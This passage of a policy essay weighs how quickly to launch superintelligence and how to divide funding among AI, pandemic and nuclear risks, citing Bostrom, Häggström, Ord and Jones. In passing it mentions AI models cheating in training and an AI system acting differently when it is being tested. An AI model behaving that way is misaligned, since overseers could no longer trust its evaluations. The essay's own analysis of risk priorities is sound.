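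The impersonal view has a problem too, because it can justify almost anything if enough people might live in the future. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* satirizes this reasoning. Its argument is that, with 10⁵² possible future lives, a project with a one-in-10⁴⁰ chance of preventing extinction would save a trillion lives on average. At $3,000 per life, donors should be willing to give the project $3 quadrillion, though the paper asks for only $1 million a year. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, or tell whether a project is more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it. The case for delaying superintelligence doesn't need such numbers, since the 40-year example uses only ordinary percentages and no estimate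 of how many people might live in the future.

### Consent, fairness and other objections

The surgery comparison leaves out the patient's right to decide. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom's 2026 paper for not discussing consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes what he calls the most momentous action in human history.

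Häggström expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the chance of living to 1,000, and would find the question crazy. He considers it a kind of paternalism to argue that they are confused and would accept the gamble if they thought about it properly. He doesn't favour such paternalism when pursuing longer lives means a 95% chance that everyone dies.

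Delaying AI also affects people who haven't agreed to it, since somebody with terminal cancer may want to take the risk and be unable to. That weakens the idea that delay is neutral, but it doesn't make imposing a delay equivalent to imposing the risk. Doctors may not perform a dangerous operation on a thousand unwilling people just because it would raise the group's average life expectancy, even though some of them would die without it.

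A rise in average life expectancy can hide very unequal outcomes. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 96% of people and give the other 4% 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 56 years, so the launch would pass his simple test, though few people would call it a success. If instead either everyone would live or everyone would die, each person would at least have the same chance. The calculation also assumes that everyone would receive the treatments, which might not happen if a few people or governments controlled the superintelligence.

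Some outcomes could be worse than an early death. A small group could build a system that obeyed them perfectly and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's formula excludes this because it assumes that life after a successful launch is worth living. The omission would be more serious if lives became very long. Suppose a successful launch would give each person 1,400 good years. A 10-percentage-point chance of extinction instead would reduce that by an average of 140 years, but the same chance of 1,400 equally bad years would reduce it by the equivalent of 280.

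The best time to launch also differs from person to person. In the simplified example, an 80-year-old with eight years left should accept a launch at any risk below 56%, so would not want to wait if the risk started at 40%. A 20-year-old with 60 years left should wait about ten years for the risk to fall to 14%. The real gap is larger, because a healthy 20-year-old is very unlikely to die in the next ten years and can wait for most of that time. Bostrom adds that poor, ill and miserable people also have less to lose. He concludes that society should generally launch earlier if it gives extra weight to the worst off.

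That conclusion changes if a life of about 70 years is already complete and later years add little. The young would then have the stronger claim, because a failed launch could deprive them of a normal life, while the old would have little left to gain. Bostrom thinks this idea confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that many old people value their lives highly, but it can't show how much anyone would value an eighth or ninth century of life.

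Häggström also complains that the paper counts people's future well-being and mostly ignores what they want. Many people want their grandchildren to have a world to live in, and would want humanity to continue even if they gained nothing from it. Bostrom considers affection for others, but only for people who already exist. Grandparents who care about their grandchildren will prefer a later launch, while young people who care about their parents will prefer an earlier one. He expects these two effects to roughly cancel out, but there is no opposite preference to offset the wish for humanity to continue.

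In an online discussion of his paper, Bostrom replied to similar criticisms that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics. He compared moral uncertainty to a parliament in which several views have seats, and thought it was useful to work out what each view implies. He also argued that governments act more as if they served their current citizens than everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on present comforts than on preventing climate change, and leave large debts to later generations.

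This is a fair description of government budgets, but it shows only that governments care less about future people, while the model requires no concern at all for whether there are any. Countries do plan for nuclear waste that will outlast everyone now alive. Even limited concern for the future can more than double the best delay, as the example with a tenth of people's own chances shows.

Häggström also fears that by publishing the half of the question that favours speed and leaving the other half for later, Bostrom will encourage people such as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who already want to build superintelligence quickly. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and possible misuse doesn't make a calculation wrong. But anyone who quotes the 97% should also mention that it compares launching now with never launching and gives no weight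 to future generations.

### What the benefits imply for priorities

Large benefits can make AI more important without making it right to launch it quickly. In the simplified person-affecting example, people have a 60% chance of living to see a successful launch if it happens immediately, and a 67% chance if it happens after a seven-year wait. If extra safety work doubled the rate at which the risk falls, from 10% to 20% a year, the best wait would be slightly shorter and the chance would rise to 76%. On the impersonal view, the same improvement would shorten the best wait from about 40 years to 24 and lower the final risk. People who want the benefits and people who fear extinction therefore both have a strong reason to support safety research, provided it works.

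They will disagree more about speed, especially if the risk is fairly low. If Ord's 20% chance of losing control were a 20% chance that everyone died, launching immediately and waiting would be equally good in the person-affecting example with progress of 10% a year. At a risk of 3%, that example would clearly favour launching immediately, while the impersonal version would still favour waiting about 15 years, a shorter wait than at 20%.

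The possibility that AI will solve other problems also affects how much work those problems deserve. If safe superintelligence is certain to arrive in ten years and then remove all other existential risks, other work can prevent at most about 0.7 percentage points of Ord's 7% per century, compared with all 7 points if superintelligence never arrives. The asymmetry argument therefore raises the relative priority of AI mostly by making long-term work on other risks less valuable, and only for people who expect superintelligence to come soon and go well.

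Work that produces results quickly, such as developing better vaccines and protective equipment, is different. It could save lives during the ten years before superintelligence arrived, when somewhat weaker AI might already be making engineered pandemics more likely. A world well defended against pandemics and nuclear war can also more safely spend longer checking its AI systems, so people who want a long delay have a particular reason to support work on the other risks.

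## Where extra money and work would reduce the most risk

Someone who considers AI the largest existential risk can still have good reasons to fund work on other risks. Funders can use scale, tractability and neglectedness to judge where the next dollar does the most good, but a government or large foundation spends enough to make a risk less neglected. It therefore has to decide how much to spend on one risk before another becomes the better choice.

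### Dividing a budget

Suppose each doubling of effort removes the same fraction of any risk, say a twentieth of its original size. The amount of risk that an extra dollar removes is then proportional to the size of the risk divided by the money already going to it. If that ratio is higher for pandemics than for AI, moving a dollar from AI to pandemics lowers the total risk. The total is lowest when the ratios are equal, which happens when each risk's share of the money matches its share of the total risk. Ord's odds give these shares:

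| | Risk | Best share of the budget | Best share if pandemic work is three times as tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 25% | 50% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1% | 0.5% |

In the last column, each doubling cuts pandemic risk by three times as large a fraction as it cuts each of the other two risks. AI is still three times as likely to cause a catastrophe, but it no longer gets more money than pandemics.

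Small errors in how a fund splits its money among the risks do little damage. If the risks are equally tractable, giving AI 60%, pandemics 39% and nuclear war 1% would leave the total risk about 0.04 percentage points above the lowest possible. An equal split would leave it about 0.5 points above. Funders can therefore disagree somewhat about the odds without wasting much money, provided no large risk is badly underfunded.

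The rule is wrong at extreme levels of spending. It implies that doubling spending twenty times would remove a risk completely, and that cutting spending towards zero would raise the risk without limit. The rule's shares also apply to everybody's combined spending, so a small donor doesn't need to divide their money the same way. They should usually give everything to whichever risk is furthest below its share.

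### Money and people in 2026

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports Coefficient Giving's recent commitments, and the AI figures cover technical safety research, security, and bringing new people into the field.

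| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million in part of the year |

*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists eleven funders, including Coefficient Giving. Its estimates add up to roughly $0.55 billion for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders give to one another. They also leave out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams.

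Philanthropists gave only tens of millions of dollars a year to reduce nuclear risk even before the MacArthur Foundation, which provided 45% of that money, left the field. If nobody has replaced its share, an extra dollar now increases the total by a percentage about 1.8 times as large as before. Governments spend far more on nuclear security, but it is hard to tell how much of that spending makes a war less likely.

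Counts of people are rougher still. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), which 80,000 Hours cites, found 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, about 600 of them in technical work. A similar count in 2022 found only 400 people altogether. The 2025 count covered only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, which is partly why 80,000 Hours prefers its own estimate of a few thousand. In the comments, the analysis's author admitted guessing what share of each organisation's staff worked on safety, perhaps too generously in some cases, while a reader thought the total was much too low.

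For comparison, 80,000 Hours notes that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people, and the World Health Organization over 8,000. The AI safety field is small next to these organizations, but most of their staff don't work on existential risks, so the comparison doesn't show whether the field is smaller than the groups of specialists in engineered pandemics or nuclear war.

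The proportional rule is another way to judge whether AI safety is still neglected. If $1.8 billion a year is the right amount for AI, the matching amounts for the other two risks depend on whose forecasts a funder believes. The next table uses Ord's odds and the 2022 tournament's median extinction forecasts, and assumes all three risks are equally tractable.

| Forecasts | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war |
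|---|---|---|
| Ord | $600 million | $18 million |
| Tournament experts | $600 million | $330 million |
| Superforecasters | $47 million | $350 million |

Coefficient Giving alone already spends more than enough on biosecurity if the superforecasters' figures are correct, but it has supplied about a quarter of the right amount so far if we use Ord's or the experts' figures. Governments and other donors add an unknown sum. The tournament's figures also suggest that philanthropists should spend several times more on nuclear war, unless governments are already doing the useful work. Someone who accepts that AI is the largest risk could therefore still reasonably conclude that additional money should go to reducing a different one.

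AI safety is less neglected than it was. Coefficient Giving's commitments have grown about sixfold in two years, which would lower a neglectedness score by about 1.6 points on 80,000 Hours' scale if all other funding had grown at the same rate. But the five largest technology investors plan to invest $828 billion in 2026, about $460 for every dollar of the $1.8 billion that these funders give to AI safety.

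The shortage now seems to be more of people than of money, and someone who can start and run a good project may be harder to find than someone to fund it. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its own grants. Only 12 days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety.

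Much more money could follow. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". The foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, according to a guess in *AI safety funder bulletin*. The bulletin reports few other new large donors, since most of the big ones have supported the field for years.

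*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) includes a scenario in which $6.84 billion becomes available in 2028, when the field could use only $0.92 billion of it well. The dates and sums are unreliable because they depend on guesses about when the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders will be able to sell shares and how much of the proceeds they will give away. But money could plausibly arrive faster than the field can use it, because organisations take time to hire and train people. Anyone who expects a large increase in funding in two years therefore has a reason to train researchers now.

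### How two organisations justify their priorities

80,000 Hours puts AI first because of an argument in five steps:

- AI could replace human labour in the most valuable fields.
- This could transform society, as farming and industry did.
- The change could be extremely fast, especially if AI speeds up AI research.
- Fast change would create several existential risks at once.
- Work on those risks is tractable but neglected.

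The third step matters most for the ranking. 80,000 Hours thinks the change would be worth preparing for even if it had only a 10% chance of happening, but admits that uncertainty about its speed makes AI harder to compare with other problems. If AI changed the world slowly, people would have more time to adapt and the risks would be lower.

The argument for tractability is the least developed. 80,000 Hours is optimistic because people choose how to design and use AI, so they can influence the result. But people also choose to build nuclear weapons and to fly between countries during pandemics, so this doesn't show that AI risk is easier to reduce than other risks. Particular methods provide better evidence, such as giving models fewer chances to cheat in training or limiting what they can access during tests. Researchers can measure the results of these methods within months, although nobody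 can measure how much they reduce the chance of extinction.

Coefficient Giving funds many causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains that the organisation tries to equalise marginal returns, so that an extra dollar would do about the same good in any of its funds. If an extra dollar would do more good in one fund, money should move there until the advantage disappears. The proportional split is based on the same reasoning, but equalising marginal returns allows for any pattern of returns and doesn't require a formula.

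The letter also describes where this method falls short. Some of Coefficient Giving's best grants became possible only after its staff had found a founder and helped to create an organisation. This work looks expensive per dollar granted at first, and a funder who compares only existing opportunities would miss it. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student project that trained people in AI safety. The project had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. Now called MATS, it trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field.

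That success is encouraging, but Coefficient Giving chose the example after seeing how it turned out. A fair estimate of the return would also include early grants that achieved nothing. Its chief executive is more candid about AI than most advocates. He writes that he at first doubted AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought, and changed his mind as AI kept improving faster than he expected. Faster progress is good evidence that the problem is urgent, but much weaker evidence that money can solve it.

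### How much a whole country should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the response to Covid. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they design safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

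What people should pay also depends on how much danger their money removes. In Jones's model, society divides its income between consumption and safety. If *s* is the share spent on safety, the best choice satisfies

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk for each 1% increase in spending, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Suppose effectiveness is a cautious 0.01, the risk is 1% and a life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying these gives 1.8%, so society should devote a little under 2% of its income to reducing the risk.

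The full model lets effectiveness fall as spending rises. Jones's main case has a 1% risk of extinction that arrives once, after ten years. Money can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

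| Assumption | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| People also care about one future generation as large as today's | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, even with no value placed on future generations. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs but zero in 33%, usually because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

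Whether the smallest risks should get any money depends on an assumption about how much good the first dollars do. Under the proportional rule, the first dollars spent on any risk are extremely valuable, so every risk gets something. In Jones's model, the first dollar does only a limited amount of good, and in the main case a risk below about 0.25% would not be worth any money. A funder who believed Jones's model would concentrate on the larger risks and spend nothing on the smallest.

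The timing of the danger matters as much as its size. The superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction through AI by 2100. If that risk is spread evenly, it is about 0.05% per decade, and the best policy in the model is to spend nothing in the next ten years. If the whole 0.38% falls within those ten years, the best policy is to spend about 5% of GDP. The experts' 3%, spread evenly over the century, is also about 0.38% per decade, so it leads to the same 5%.

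These percentages are far more than the field could use today. Even 1% of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, more than 150 times what the listed funders expect to give worldwide. Nobody knows what the first few billions would achieve, and Jones chose the effectiveness figures to cover a wide range, without data on past safety work. In the Covid comparison, most of the cost was lost output, which suggests that a country could also give up output for safety by accepting slower AI progress. Jones also suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

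This reasoning also applies to risks other than AI. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They think a democracy can't base its policy on the value of all future generations, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now. Jones's model would work for any of the three risks, given suitable figures for the size of the risk and the effect of spending on it.

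### How soon the danger might arrive

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

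Their main reason is a report in which METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's help with the research sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

Ord was much less sure that the change was close. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He meant systems that could take over the world and had at least doubled the speed of scientific progress. He doubted that AI improving itself would set off an intelligence explosion. Even a brilliant system trained in a data centre might resemble a new graduate, able to learn any job but without the experience to run a large company. He thought gaining this experience could take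 from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

The two forecasts differ partly because they describe different events. An AI that replaces researchers could arrive years before one that transforms the economy, unless the first quickly builds the second. Ord also spoke four months before METR published its estimate, which might have moved his median. But METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues could not work out why their model had failed to predict the estimate. A result that is very unlikely under a model can mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong.

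The recent record slightly favours the earlier dates. Todd found that developments AI company leaders expected within six months generally happened within six to 18 months, while most other forecasters expected them later than they happened. But that record covers only 18 months of mostly measurable progress, and is weaker evidence of how quickly AI will change whole economies.

Neither forecast justifies planning for a single date. Ord said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, and he thinks governments give too little weight to an early arrival. Work that would help if it came early is more neglected, and society would be least prepared in that case. This work includes securing model files against theft, testing the systems that companies already have, and drafting emergency agreements. Treaties, new institutions and unproven approaches to alignment may take a decade,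 and work on them would be wasted if transformative AI arrived next year. Ord's example is a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away but might be the most important project of all if it were ten years away.

The rule for dividing money between risks also works for dividing it between dates. Suppose there is a 30% chance that dangerous AI arrives early and a 70% chance that it arrives late, and that an early arrival is twice as likely to end in catastrophe. If projects for the two cases are equally tractable, those for an early arrival should get 46% of the money, because their weight is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 out of a total of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. Funders can pay for some of the late-arrival projects later, which is a reason to favour the early-arrival ones now. That doesn't apply to projects that need many years whatever their budget, such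 as training experts or building support for a treaty.

Ord thinks people can divide their time in different ways. Somebody with contacts in government might work on next year's emergency while a graduate student develops a method that needs ten years. It would be a mistake for everybody to plan for the same date. Coefficient Giving has one team planning for AI to arrive within the next few years, while its other teams spread their work over different dates.

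### Reasons to put other risks first

Several biosecurity measures would work even if we didn't know exactly how a disaster would start. Coefficient Giving's plan has four parts: better protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that stop germs from spreading, systems that can detect an unknown pathogen, and fast development of treatments and vaccines. A good respirator protects its wearer whether a virus escaped from a laboratory, was released by a terrorist or evolved in a bat. Engineers can also test it in advance without worrying that the virus will act differently because it is being tested, as an AI system might.

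Governments have decades of experience with nuclear inspections, hotlines between leaders and limits on weapons. Those methods have sometimes failed, but negotiators know what a useful nuclear agreement looks like, whereas anyone trying to write a treaty on superintelligence first has to decide what to measure.

These advantages matter if they let money remove more risk. On Ord's odds, doubling pandemic work would have to remove three times as large a fraction of pandemic risk as doubling AI work removes of AI risk to justify equal budgets. That is possible, given how concrete the biological methods are. On the superforecasters' odds, the fraction would have to be 38 times as large, which is much harder to believe.

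Wider comparisons of global catastrophes don't always favour a focus on AI either. RAND, a research organisation, compared six hazards for the US government in its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024): AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. It concluded that the overall danger had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade. It also treated AI partly as something that could amplify the other hazards. RAND studied catastrophes in general, most of which humanity could survive, so its assessment doesn't directly show which risk is most likely to end humanity's prospects.

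If AI amplifies other risks, that supports spending on both AI safety and the risks AI makes worse. Suppose the chance of an engineered pandemic ending in catastrophe is 2% without AI, and AI doubles it to 4%. Respirators and vaccines that halve the danger would remove one percentage point without AI but two with it, so AI makes the biological work more valuable. A safeguard that stopped AI from helping attackers would also remove two points by itself, but only one if the respirators and vaccines were already in place, because there would be less danger left for AI to double.

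Similarly, if AI shortens the time leaders have to assess a warning of nuclear attack, an agreement that gives them more time becomes more useful. AI might also reduce some of these risks, for example by finding vaccines faster. A funder who counted only AI's harmful effects would put too much money into preparing for them.

### Making society more resilient

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan propose a broader alternative to ranking risks one by one. They accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of its effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. A new drug still has to pass clinical trials, however quickly AI discovers it, so they ask whether drug testing could become faster and more efficient. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by Narayanan and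 Kapoor with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, made a related argument and compared AI with electricity and the internet.

Some people expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on aligning every model or keeping it from spreading. They favour a broad set of defences, including alignment, and call resilience the most neglected. A resilient society could lose some systems to an attack or an accident without losing the rest. For example, hospitals could keep working if their software failed, and banks could check payments in more than one way.

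Many of these measures would help whatever caused the disaster, so nobody has to settle whether accidents or misuse are more dangerous. They would also reduce harms much smaller than extinction, which makes them easier to test and to defend to taxpayers. However, they may fail in the worst cases. A backup system for hospitals is useful against a criminal with an AI tool, but less useful against a superintelligence that can also attack the backup.

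The choice depends largely on how fast AI changes from a tool that people can defend against into something much more powerful. Lifland and colleagues expect this to happen soon, so they want the industry to pause or substantially slow its most advanced work, and an international agreement to follow. Kapoor and colleagues think AI's results on tasks with checkable answers give a misleading impression of its general research ability. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by advanced AI agents. Those tests are good evidence about the agents they used, but they will need to be repeated often because many earlier AI failures lasted only a few months.

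Resilience may not stay neglected for long if the OpenAI Foundation spends most of its $25 billion on it. But the term is becoming less precise, because the foundation's resilience programme includes biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. More money for "resilience" could therefore leave hospitals and power grids no better prepared.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out present harms

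Some critics object to making extinction from AI a high priority because they think it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, false information and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and urged people to discuss actual risks instead. Others say the subject suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a distant superintelligence than their current products.

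Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online survey experiments. Between February and June 2024, they recruited 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain, and divided them into four groups. The first group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, the second read about its immediate harms, the third read about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. All four groups then rated the different dangers.

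People who read about existential risk became more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently become less worried about immediate harms, and in the first study they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing them. People in every group of the third and largest study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

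In the second study, however, the existential headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious the immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third study found no such drop among its 4,800 participants, so the second result may have been due to chance. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large, immediate effect on public opinion, although a small one remains possible.

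Studies in which people read five headlines can't show what happens to budgets or laws. A voter can worry about two problems at once, but a parliament may have time for only one AI bill, and a ministry may have only one team to write it. Five headlines are also very different from years of news coverage, speeches and lobbying. A study of crowding out in government would have to track money, staff and legislative time, and estimate what officials would have done if nobody had raised the risk of extinction.

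Coefficient Giving's plans for 2026 are mildly reassuring about whether AI funding takes money from other causes. While increasing its spending on AI and biosecurity, the funder also planned large increases for global health and farm animals. Its total budget was growing, though the other causes might have received even more if it had not funded AI. Its plans are also weak evidence about funding for groups that work on biased algorithms or lost jobs, because those groups often depend on other donors.

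Attention to present harms might help even people who care mainly about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. People avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth, but they respond more strongly to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. Some measures, such as independent tests before release and legal liability for harm, address both present harms and extinction. But a rule against biased hiring software would do almost nothing to stop a misaligned superintelligence, and a campaign that gained support by talking about jobs could still end with a law that left the risk of extinction unchanged.
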